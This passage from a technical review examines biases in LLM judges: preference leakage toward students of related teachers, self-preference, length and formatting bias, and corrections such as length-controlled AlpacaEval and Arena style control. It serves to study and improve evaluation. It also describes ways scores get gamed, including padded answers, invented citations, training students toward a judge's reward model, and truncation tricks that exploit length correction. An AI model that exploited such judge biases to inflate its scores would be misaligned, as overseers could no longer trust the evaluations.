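The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Three repetitions of the Mistral experiment gave almost the same scores, but when the team reworded the judges' instructions, the GPT-4o and Gemini score on Arena-Hard rose from 28.7% to 38.7%. An experiment in Chinese, with Qwen-3-8B students, gave an average of 32.1%, compared with 25.7% in English.

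### How relatedness and training change the score

For cost reasons, Li and colleagues ran most of their further tests only on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the pair with the 23.6% score. They began with the relation between teacher and judge:

| Relation of the judge to the teacher | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The teacher had itself trained on the judge's answers, and taught with new prompts | 22.3% |
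| The teacher had itself trained on the judge's answers, and taught with the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same series (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges) | 8.9% |
| Older series (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges) | 2.8% |

For the two inheritance results, a Mistral student of GPT-4o or Gemini wrote new answers, and the team trained another Mistral model on them. The original teachers then graded these second-generation students, and most of the leakage remained. So an evaluator who checks only the immediate source of the training data could miss a relationship between judge and student that still affects the score.

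The drop within families is harder to interpret because older judges are not only less related to the teacher but also weaker. A judge that often guesses will give every student a win rate closer to 50%, which would shrink the score even if the judge's preferences had not changed. Still, the results suggest that leakage from a same-family judge can be much smaller than the headline figure. Chi and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older model from the same company, to compare GPT-5-Chat with its student, so the 23.6% result is a poor guide to leakage in that comparison.

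The training method mattered at least as much. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers gave the 23.6% score, while preference optimisation gave 5.2%. For preference optimisation, the team first fine-tuned Mistral on human-written answers, then had each teacher choose the better of two answers to each prompt and applied DPO to the choices. Putting four of a teacher's answers in the student's prompt as examples, without training on them, gave −2.7%.

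Li and colleagues link the low DPO score to earlier evidence that training on pairs reduces memorisation. But the DPO students were also trained only on which of two answers a teacher preferred, so they had much less of the teacher's own writing to copy. Under either explanation, training on a model's judgements may pass on less of its preferences than training on its text, at least after a single round.

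Mixing in other data helps only gradually. The team cut the teacher's share of the training text to between 10% and 70% and filled the rest with human-written answers or answers from various other models. The score rose with the teacher's share, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared.

Smaller students tended to have slightly higher scores. Among LLaMA-3 students the score fell from 26.8% at 1 billion parameters to 23.4% at 8 billion, and among Qwen-3 students from 31.8% at 0.6 billion to 25.6% at 14 billion. The Qwen-2.5 students were an exception, and their score peaked at 35.4% at 3 billion. Li and colleagues suggest that a small model may learn little from its training text except features that recur constantly, such as format. If so, judged scores need the most care when the students are small, and these students also have the most to gain from distillation.

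### What the judges respond to

The judges could not reliably identify their own students. When shown one answer and asked whether one of their students had written it, they were right between 41.0% and 53.2% of the time. When asked to pick their student's answer from a pair, GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and LLaMA 29.8%. LLaMA's result is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it may have distinguished the answers but attributed them to the wrong models.

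The students' answers were nevertheless easy to tell apart. The team trained BERT, a small and much older language model, on 80% of the answers and tested it on the rest. It correctly identified which of the three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time. BERT had labelled examples to learn from and the judges did not, so their results are not directly comparable. But BERT's accuracy shows that each teacher consistently affects its student's writing. A judge could respond to that effect without being able to identify its source, which fits the predictability explanation of self-preference better than the recognition one.

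Mathematics questions produced the least leakage, and open-ended questions, such as those about writing, produced more. Leakage was also high on programming questions, perhaps because judges read the code instead of running it. Most claims that a student equals its teacher are based on open-ended chat prompts, where a judge's taste can affect the verdict most.

To find out which features matter, Li and colleagues had Qwen-3-8B rewrite the students' answers, keeping the meaning but removing one kind of feature at a time. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge because Google had withdrawn the older model.

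| Students' answers | GPT-4o and Gemini | LLaMA and Gemini | GPT-4o and LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

Removing style or format roughly halved the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, which is good evidence that surface features account for much of the leakage there. For LLaMA and Gemini, more than three quarters of the score remained. Changing the wording, which Li and colleagues consider a minor factor, still cut the GPT-4o and Gemini score by over a third. The same Qwen model rewrote every answer, however, and it may have removed more than the one feature it was instructed to remove. Having Qwen rewrite the answers without targeting any feature would have shown how much of the drop came from rewriting itself.

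### Changing the teacher and keeping the judge

An evaluator can also look for leakage by holding the judge fixed and training the same student on different teachers. Xie, Syu and Lee (2024), in *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, did this because they worried that GPT-4, their judge, might favour students of GPT-4. They cut web articles in two at a random point, had a teacher write the missing second half, and fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the result. With 10,000 articles per teacher, GPT-4 gave these scores on MT-Bench:

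| Teacher | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.75 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.87 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 6.45 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.63 |

The student trained on text from GPT-4 Turbo, a relative of the judge GPT-4, scored neither highest nor lowest. The result was similar with only 1,000 articles per teacher, when GPT-4 Turbo's student scored 6.28 and Claude's students scored between 6.12 and 6.30. If GPT-4 gave students of its own family a large bonus in this setting, the other teachers' training text must have been enough better to offset it.

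The weakness of this design is that changing the teacher changes both the student's quality and its resemblance to the judge, and scores from a single judge cannot separate the two effects. The students were also trained to finish news articles, which gave them little opportunity to copy how GPT-4 answers questions, so this test would probably show less leakage than ordinary distillation. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their students' gains on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard might partly come from imitating GPT-4's and Claude's style, and they call for expert evaluation.

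In their most striking result, training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model on 80,000 articles that GPT-4 Turbo had completed raised its Arena-Hard win rate from 46.6% to 57.0%, slightly above the newer Llama 3.1's 55.7%. GPT-4 Turbo was both the teacher and the judge, so this result most needs checking with a different judge, but the MT-Bench comparison with Claude does not cover it.

A small test with current models found no consistent leakage. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write 4,000 coaching conversations for students of dental hygiene. They trained Granite-4.1-8B, an open IBM model, and Qwen3-8B on sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,800 of these conversations. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then scored the trained models' answers to 200 further scenarios on seven measures, such as correctness and safety.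 If Claude favours models trained on Claude's text, its scores should rise relative to GPT's as the amount of that text grows.

Nine of the 14 combinations of model and measure changed by more than chance would explain. Three moved in the predicted direction and six in the opposite direction, and no measure moved as predicted for both models. On correctness, scored from 0 to 1, Claude's lead over GPT widened from 0.059 to 0.168 for the Qwen student but narrowed from 0.200 to 0.148 for the Granite student.

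This is weak evidence against leakage. DeShong and colleagues could detect bias only if it grew between 1,000 and 3,800 examples, but a student may pick up most of its teacher's style from the first thousand. The GPT judge also received Claude's own answer as a reference when scoring correctness and completeness, which may have pulled its scores towards Claude's. They trained each model once, many scores were near the maximum, and they call GPT-6.1 Sol an imperfect control. No experiment from 2026 appears to have repeated the full crossed design of Li and colleagues with current models.

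Changing the judge does not always change the result. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), eight judges graded the same student answers on language, image and video tasks. All eight ranked three training methods in the same order. One of those methods distils from a 27-billion-parameter teacher. Leakage may still have shifted the scores, but not by enough to change the ranking. The test ranks methods of training a student, so it doesn't show whether any student matched the teacher.

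### Judges that learned from a teacher

Many developers have a large commercial model grade some examples, then train a small open model on its verdicts and use the small model as the judge. The small judge is cheaper and may seem independent, particularly if it comes from another company. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that such a judge can inherit its teacher's preference for the teacher's own writing.

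The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on about 3,400 comparisons, each with a verdict and a written explanation, and varied which model supplied the verdicts and explanations. They then tested the resulting judges on human votes from Chatbot Arena and on part of OffsetBias, a set of trick questions for judges. In that part, GPT-4 wrote every worse answer, following instructions to go off topic or include errors, and another model wrote the better one.

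| Source of the judge's training verdicts | Agreement with Chatbot Arena votes | Accuracy on OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Mistral) | 46.2% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5% | 36.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.5% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4 | 58.3% | 18.2% |

With GPT-4 as its teacher, the judge agreed most with human votes but had the lowest accuracy on OffsetBias, the bias test. A developer who checked only agreement with human votes would therefore choose the judge that most often accepts a bad answer from GPT-4. Using GPT-3.5, a relative of GPT-4, as the teacher also lowered accuracy on OffsetBias, while using Qwen raised it slightly.

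Part of the bias came from the explanations in the training data. Liu and colleagues kept only the comparisons on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had reached the same verdict, so the two training sets differed only in the reasons given. The GPT-4-trained judge still scored 5.0 points lower on OffsetBias than the GPT-3.5-trained judge, compared with 8.7 points lower when all the data was used. In examples the researchers examined, GPT-4 praised depth and rich detail in its feedback, and the judge trained on that feedback rewarded those qualities in an answer that missed the topic.

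The experiment has one confound. GPT-4 wrote all the bad answers, which were deliberately bad but designed to look convincing. Even the original Mistral was right less than a third of the time. The GPT-4-trained judge may have become worse at spotting convincing bad answers from any source, rather than more inclined to favour GPT-4's. Testing it on deliberately bad answers from other models would have distinguished between these explanations.

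### A student against its own teacher

None of these experiments compares a student with its own teacher under related and unrelated judges. Li and colleagues matched students of different teachers, Xie and colleagues compared separate scores, and DeShong and colleagues looked for a trend. Their results show how a related judge might lift a student above its rivals on a leaderboard. They don't show whether it would lift the student above its teacher, and it may even do the opposite.

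Write the judge's margin in favour of the student as a sum of three differences, each being the student's value minus the teacher's:

M = ΔQ + ΔF + ΔS

ΔQ is the difference in answer quality. ΔF is the difference in the credit this judge gives for familiar text. ΔS is the difference in the credit it gives for length, formatting and tone that it favours regardless of which model uses them. Real judges may not simply add these together, and a familiar layout could count towards both ΔF and ΔS, but the sum helps to track the direction of each effect.

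Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-4o as judge gives a familiarity bonus of ten points to its own text, seven to its student's and two to text by Gemini's student. GPT-4o's student then gains five points against Gemini's student but loses three against GPT-4o. A judge can therefore have a high preference leakage score even if it puts its student at a disadvantage against the teacher. Using a reference opponent changes little, because the opponent's own bonus cancels out when an evaluator compares the student's margin over it with the teacher's, and the three-point deficit remains.

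The likely direction of each term depends on how the judge is related to the two models:

| Judge | Familiarity, ΔF | Style, ΔS | Published case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher | Against the student | Either way; small if the student copies closely | Xwin-LM |
| A sibling of the teacher | Against the student, probably less strongly | Either way | Vicuna; the GPT-5-Chat student |
| The source of the student's preference labels | Depends on who wrote the training text | For the student | Xwin-LM |
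| Unrelated to both | Near zero | Either way | The Qwen2.5-1.5B student in *daDPO* |

When the teacher is the judge, self-preference should usually help the teacher, as it helped all eight judges in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues. A teacher may also be a poor judge of the cases that would show its student is better, where the student is right and the teacher is wrong. To judge these correctly, the teacher has to reject its own mistake, which Qwen2.5-72B usually failed to do in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

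Li and colleagues may have measured directly whether GPT-4 favours its students, the models trained on its outputs. Using comparisons with human labels, they calculated how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred a target model than wrongly rejected it, and found a difference of 17.8 percentage points. The main text describes the sample as comparisons that include a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna, but the appendix describes it as comparisons between GPT-4 and such a student, with GPT-4 as the target. If the appendix is right, GPT-4 favoured itself over its students, as self-preference would predict.

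Even then, the size of that figure would be doubtful. Without ties, the calculation gives the same result as Wataoka and colleagues' bias measure, and it is just as sensitive to close calls among the few cases where people preferred the weaker model.

The familiarity gap should narrow as a student becomes a better copy of its teacher. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) gives a rough measure of this for one Qwen teacher and student. A small Llama model received an answer from each and had to identify the teacher's. Among pairs where the order of the answers did not affect its choice, it was right 65.8% of the time before distillation and about 58% afterwards. For a perfect copy, ΔF would be zero under every judge. On this reasoning, familiarity should count against a student less as training proceeds, but never in its favour.

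Both models' answers are probably familiar to a judge from the teacher's family, but the teacher's are more so. The 6.7-point family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured involved no distillation, so it describes the teacher's advantage under such a judge. The student gains some of that advantage from the training text. Its share seems modest, since the leakage score was 8.9% for models in the same series, compared with 23.6% for the same model. Familiarity would therefore have helped ChatGPT against Vicuna. It would also have helped GPT-5-Chat against the student that slightly outscored it, unless GPT-5-Chat's text is no more familiar to GPT-4o than the student's.

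Preference labels train the student on what the judge likes to read, which may differ from what the judge writes. The teacher has usually had no such training on its own verdicts. If GPT-4 prefers more thorough answers than it tends to write, a student trained on its choices can become more thorough than GPT-4 and beat it. In that direct comparison, the judge's bias favours the student. Li and colleagues' DPO score of 5.2% suggests a small effect, but they made only one pass over a fixed set of pairs. The Xwin-LM pipeline used GPT-4's verdicts in several successive stages of training, which puts much stronger pressure on the student to match GPT-4's preferences.

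Xwin-LM's win over GPT-4 therefore belongs in two rows of the table. Self-preference would have counted against the student, so its lead must have come from better answers, training on GPT-4's verdicts or stylistic features that GPT-4 rewards in any text.

Familiarity should matter little with an unrelated judge, even though such a judge is not neutral about machine-written text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between product descriptions written by people and by models. Every model picked GPT-4's descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, with no detectable extra preference for its own. This shared preference should mostly cancel out between a student and its teacher, since both are models, unless distillation made the student's text more typical of language models in general.

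A judge can also be unrelated to the teacher but related to the student's base model. Ma and colleagues used Qwen judges to grade a Qwen student, and any preference for related models would favour that student over a teacher from another family. DeShong and colleagues looked for such a preference with a Qwen judge and a Granite judge, using Google's Gemma as a control. None of their 14 comparisons clearly showed it. In the only clear difference, the Qwen judge graded the Qwen student's correctness more harshly than Gemma did.

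### Could a student's text be more predictable to the teacher than its own?

Familiarity need not favour the teacher, because a model's own writing may not be the text it predicts best. A model that samples its answers sometimes picks an unlikely token, and a student that learned only the teacher's most common choices would do so less often. The student's text could then have a lower perplexity for the teacher than the teacher's own text, which would turn ΔF in the student's favour.

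An invented example with four possible next tokens shows how this could happen and how easily it could fail:

| Token | Teacher's probability | Student A's | Student B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Next most likely | 25% | 15% | 15% |
| Less likely | 14.9% | 5% | 0% |
| Very unlikely | 0.1% | 0% | 5% |
| Perplexity of the text to the teacher | 2.57 | 2.04 | 2.62 |

Student A concentrates probability on the teacher's most likely token, so its text is more predictable to the teacher than the teacher's own text. Student B does the same but picks an unlikely token one time in twenty, which is enough to cancel the advantage. Weak students often pick unlikely tokens, so the effect, if it exists, should be limited to students that copy the teacher very well.

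This is a hypothesis, because no published experiment appears to have measured how predictable a student's chat answers are to its teacher, compared with the teacher's own. The indirect evidence is mixed. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) derives a condition under which a student trained on one sampled answer per prompt will, on average, have a narrower range of outputs than its teacher. The condition held in nearly all the cases tested, but the test measured how much the answers varied in meaning, not in tokens. *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models* (2025) shows a similar narrowing in a toy problem, where a simple student trained on samples from a selective teacher concentrated on the most likely region and ignored much of the rest. GAD students did the same in the toy experiment by Chi and colleagues.

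*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), however, examined distillation during pretraining and found that most students that became better at predicting text also became less confident, with their probabilities more spread out. This does not refute the hypothesis, because pretraining is very different from fine-tuning on a chatbot's finished answers, but it shows that distillation does not always cause narrowing.

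A narrower student also isn't necessarily more predictable to its teacher, since it could concentrate on answers that the teacher finds unlikely. On-policy distillation that penalises tokens the teacher rates as unlikely should push a student towards the pattern of Student A, while plain copying allows more of Student B's mistakes. If the teacher's settings already make it pick its most likely token at nearly every step, a student can't become much more predictable than the teacher.

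The hypothesis is easy to test with an open teacher, because researchers can read its token probabilities directly. The Qwen2.5-14B teacher and Llama students from Chi and colleagues' second experiment would be suitable. Researchers could use the teacher to measure the perplexity of its own answers and of each student's answers to the same prompts. Familiarity could favour a student only if the student's answers had lower perplexity than the teacher's.

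## Length, formatting and training towards the judge

A judge can also overrate a student for its style (the ΔS term), even when the student's text is not familiar to it. The student benefits if its answers are longer or more attractively formatted than its teacher's. This can happen by accident, or because the developer used the judge's verdicts to train or select the student.

### Padding, formatting and confident tone

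Zheng and colleagues (2023) took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the new list before the old one, so that an answer with five points became one with ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 did so in 2 (8.7%). All three correctly declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so the errors came from the reworded repetition. GPT-4 rarely preferred the padded version even though it had written the padding, but with so few answers its true failure rate could be from about 1% to 28%.

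Padding still biases weak judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a verbosity bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B when one answer included a fixed, harmless filler string, compared with roughly 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues had another model lengthen the worse answer in each pair. Qwen3-4B's verdicts were consistent 73.9% of the time when it answered immediately and 83.5% when it reasoned first.

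Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no length bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench. The correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. But they didn't test padded answers, and a plain correlation can miss a preference for longer answers if the longer answers in the sample happen to be slightly worse. They also warn against generalising beyond the one set of grading instructions they used.

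Tests with controlled pairs are less reassuring. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 50 pairs with the same content, one version in plain prose and the other in markdown, with markup for headings, bold text and bullet points. Another 50 pairs each contained an answer and a version about 2.8 times as long. The scores below are the share of pairs in which the judge chose the markdown or longer version, minus the share in which it chose the other.

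| Judge | Lean towards markdown | Lean towards the longer version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people compared 30 of the formatting pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97% of them. The length results are harder to interpret as bias, because an answer nearly three times as long may contain useful extra information.

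GPT-4o graded the GAD students, whose answers were longer than their teacher's. Soumik found GPT-4o nearly neutral towards length, which makes length a less likely explanation of the students' lead. However, Soumik used a minimal prompt, whereas Chi and colleagues told GPT-4o to consider the level of detail.

Style has less influence when one answer is plainly wrong. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to make wrong answers more attractive and correct ones less so. In the test of tone, for example, wrong answers became assertive and correct ones hesitant. They also tested length, using an existing set of pairs. The table gives the share of 500 pairs in which each judge still chose the correct answer.

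| Advantage of the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident tone | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Professional formatting | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Greater length | 94.0% | 95.0% | 76.4% |
| Invented citations | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |

Their main results include no scores for unaltered answers, so the judges might have made some of these errors anyway. The judges were still clearly weakest on invented citations. An explicit warning in the prompt raised Claude's accuracy on them to 90.6%, but Gemma's only to 74.8%.

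The two experiments are compatible. Even if formatting seldom outweighs an error in a judge's verdict, it may still decide between two answers with the same content. When a student is close to its teacher in quality, many comparisons will be between such answers, and a consistent difference in formatting could decide a large share of them.

### Taking length out of AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval's designers at first left length uncorrected because human raters also favoured longer answers. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, the preference for length was easy to exploit. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo's answers under different prompts with its standard answers, which have a win rate of 50% by definition. Asking the model to be concise lowered its win rate to 22.9%, and asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

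Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were the same length. It starts with a logistic regression, which predicts the probability that the judge prefers model m to the baseline b on prompt x:

P(m preferred) = σ( [θ_m − θ_b] + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + [ψ_m − ψ_b] · γ_x )

The function σ converts any number into a probability. The first term is the difference in general strength between the two models. In the second, ΔL is the difference in length and s is its standard deviation, and the tanh function flattens out so that very large differences count for little more than large ones. The third term allows for prompts that the baseline finds easier or harder. The calculation then has three steps:

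1. Estimate the difficulty γ_x of each of the 805 prompts from the verdicts on all models.
2. Fit the other coefficients for each model separately, including φ, which measures how strongly that model's results depend on length.
3. Set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for every prompt, and average the results.

Suppose a student's strength term is −0.2, its extra length contributes +0.5 on every prompt, and the difficulty term is zero. Its uncorrected win rate is σ(0.3), or 57%. Removing the length term lowers the win rate to σ(−0.2), or 45%, so the student now loses more often than it wins.

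After the correction, the three versions of GPT-4 Turbo ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and rose 20 places. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, increased from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. That gain is small, and with a p-value of 0.07 it could be due to chance.

Xwin-LM's announcement that it had passed GPT-4 predates this correction, which later raised the leaderboard's main GPT-4 entry from 23.6% to 38.1%. GPT-4 had therefore been winning less often on the uncorrected benchmark because its answers were short, and a student could overtake it partly by writing more. The judge and baseline had changed since Xwin-LM's announcement, so these figures do not show how much of its lead came from length.

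### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Human votes need a similar correction. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that ran Chatbot Arena, added style to the Bradley–Terry model behind the site's ratings. That model gives each chatbot a strength β and chooses the strengths that best predict the votes. The extended version is

P(A beats B) = σ( β_A − β_B + γ · z )

Here z contains four differences between the answers: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. LMSYS divides each difference by the two answers' total and then normalises the result. Because of the division, a gap of 20 tokens counts for far more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The weights γ measure how much voters reward each feature. Ranking the models by β alone is equivalent to setting z to zero, as if every pair of answers had the same style.

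Length had a weight of 0.249, and none of the formatting features exceeded 0.031. One extra unit of normalised length would raise an even chance of winning to 56%. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

Controlling for style moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. It also reversed an order that resembles a student beating its teacher. GPT-4o-mini had ranked 6th, one place above the August 2024 version of the much larger GPT-4o, but it fell to 11th while the larger model rose to 6th. No model judge was involved, so people's preferences about style can also put a small model ahead of a larger relative.

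### Where the corrections fail

A regression can remove the effects of only the features its designers measure, and neither correction covers invented citations or a confident tone. Arena, as the site is now called, later added a control for sentiment, but warns that a positive tone may itself be associated with better answers. These corrections are also unlikely to eliminate preference leakage, since rewriting the students' answers to remove their style left most of it in place for one pair of judges.

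AlpacaEval's correction may also work poorly for a student whose answers are always much longer than the baseline's. The regression estimates the effect of length by comparing prompts where the length difference is large with prompts where it is small. If the difference barely varies, the regression can't distinguish the effect of length from general strength. Dubois and colleagues deliberately keep φ, the length coefficient, small to prevent cheating, which makes the regression more likely to count the effect of length as strength. A uniformly wordy student may therefore keep part of its unearned lead.

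Correcting for length can also go too far and subtract real quality. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that works through a reasoning problem step by step, which makes it both longer and more likely to be right. In Soumik's experiment, when the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, all five judges correctly preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of pairs. If distillation has taught a student to finish explanations that its teacher leaves incomplete, a length correction will erase part of a real improvement.

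Length corrections can also create new ways to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to brevity. Limiting the length coefficient φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

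If the student's lead disappears after correcting for length, its wins were associated with longer answers. Testing whether the extra length was padding requires an experiment that changes length while keeping content fixed.

### Training on what the judge likes

A developer can train the student to match the judge's preferences, as Xwin-LM's developers did with a reward model built on GPT-4's verdicts. The student can then learn preferred features that no regression measures. Reward models also favour longer answers, according to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), so a student trained to raise its reward may learn to write more.

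The AlpacaEval leaderboard fits this account. The largest falls after length control were among open models trained on preference data. Three high-ranking entries fell eight places each, and all three had PairRM, a small reward model, in their names. One entry's score fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, and its answers were about 28% longer than the baseline's.

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, preference training produced much less preference leakage than training on the teacher's text. That doesn't establish that preference training is harmless, because the leakage score doesn't measure preferences that the two judges share. If GPT-4o and Gemini both give higher scores to thorough, well-formatted answers, training a model on either one's choices will raise its scores from both, and replacing a related judge with an unrelated one would not expose the problem.

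Training on prompts like those in the test can also have a large effect. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of Chatbot Arena data. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that the result is not evidence about human votes, because Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and uses a model as the judge. That is a fair objection to the paper's claim about the Arena, but claims about student models usually rest on benchmarks like Arena-Hard.

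### Picking the best of 48 checkpoints

Training produces many saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, and developers have to choose one. Chi and colleagues chose theirs partly by GPT-4o's scores. If a developer chooses a checkpoint by its score and then reports that score, the reported score will be too high on average, even with a perfectly fair judge.

Suppose all the checkpoints are equally good, with true score μ, and each measured score includes an independent, normally distributed error with standard error σ. The expected score of the best of n is

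E[best score] = μ + σ · m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 48 checkpoints, m(48) is about 2.2. On a test of 500 prompts without ties, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The best of 48 students that all exactly match their teacher would therefore be expected to score about 55%, and the usual significance test, which assumes a single attempt, would call that a real lead.

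In practice the errors are correlated, because neighbouring checkpoints give similar answers to the same prompts. If every pair of errors has correlation r, part of the error is common to all the checkpoints and cannot affect which one wins. The inflation shrinks to σ · √(1 − r) · m(n):

| Number of checkpoints | Independent errors | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 standard errors | 0.4 | 0.2 |
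| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 48 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

In the same example, at a correlation of 0.9, the best of 48 gains about 1.6 percentage points, which is enough to turn a tie into a narrow win but too little to explain a large lead.

Developers choose the top-scoring checkpoint because, if the checkpoints really differ, doing so also finds a better model. When the true differences have the same spread as independent scoring errors, half of the winner's expected margin over the average checkpoint is due to luck.

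Choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another corrects for luck. The random errors on the new prompts had no part in the choice, so their expected value is zero. The judge's bias remains, however. If one checkpoint scores highest because GPT-4o gives higher scores to its style, it will have the same advantage on the new prompts.

### How students rank with judges and with voters

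If model judges favour students of related models, those students should rank higher on a judged leaderboard than on one based on human votes. Li and colleagues checked this for Vicuna, whose three sizes ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, than in Chatbot Arena. The judge itself ranked 1.00 place higher. They conclude that preference leakage affects the rankings more than self-preference does.

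Three models are too few to support that conclusion. The Vicuna models gained four places in total, an average of 1.33, so a shift of one place by one model changes the average by a third of a place. All three came from the same team and were trained on similar data, so they are closer to one case than three. GPT-4 Turbo was at the top of AlpacaEval in March 2024, and a model near the top has little room to move up. The comparison also leaves out students of unrelated teachers, which might have risen just as far.

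The general disagreement between the two leaderboards is larger than either effect. For n models whose ranks differ by d places, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / [ n(n² − 1) ]

With 38 models, a correlation of 0.98 implies a typical (root mean square) difference of 2.2 places, and 0.94 implies 3.8. If Li and colleagues ranked a similar set of models, a gain of one place is well within the ordinary variation. Even a high correlation is therefore weak evidence about the order of a student and teacher that are adjacent in the ranking.

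There is little evidence on other imitation models, and no published study appears to have compared a larger group of them on both kinds of leaderboard. Li and colleagues thought it would be too expensive to grade every AlpacaEval entry with other judges. The human evidence comes mainly from separate experiments, and the results depend on how people graded. The Berkeley crowd workers gave overall verdicts and were misled by style, while Ye and colleagues' raters scored each skill separately and noticed the student models' weaker logic.

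### Chatbot Arena as a check on model judges

Arena ratings come from human votes, which would be free of family preference, but Singh and colleagues show that the ratings have a selection problem. Companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. To see how much a company could gain this way, the team entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

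Arena replied, correctly, that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. With margins of about 21 points either way, two copies of the same model would differ by 12 points on average, but a company would still keep the higher score.

The dispute is mostly about how large the gain is. Singh and colleagues report their simulation's result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena points out that such figures depend on how much the simulated models vary, which Singh's team chose arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes arrive. The formula for the best of n gives a similar figure, about 14 points for 50 equally good models with 3,000 votes each against evenly matched opponents. An 11-point gain would raise a 50% win rate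 to 51.6%, so luck in selection matters only for claims of a narrow lead.

Training towards the voters is a greater concern. In April 2025, the Arena's operators said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the version Meta had released publicly. A student's rating could likewise belong to an unreleased version, and new votes would not remove an advantage that comes from pleasing voters.

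These problems can also work against a student. A university group is likely to enter one version, while the commercial teacher's published score may be the best of many. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories in the months they examined, although Arena says its rules allow any developer to test private models. Open models also appeared in fewer contests, and the site had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, many of them open, without announcing it. An old student's rating may therefore be based on contests against models its teacher never faced.

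Even without these effects, the ratings are too imprecise to support most claims that a student matches its teacher. If the two ratings each have a margin of error of 20 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 28. The student would have to win roughly 54% of direct comparisons before its lead could be distinguished from chance.

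## Students that beat their teachers on tasks with checkable answers

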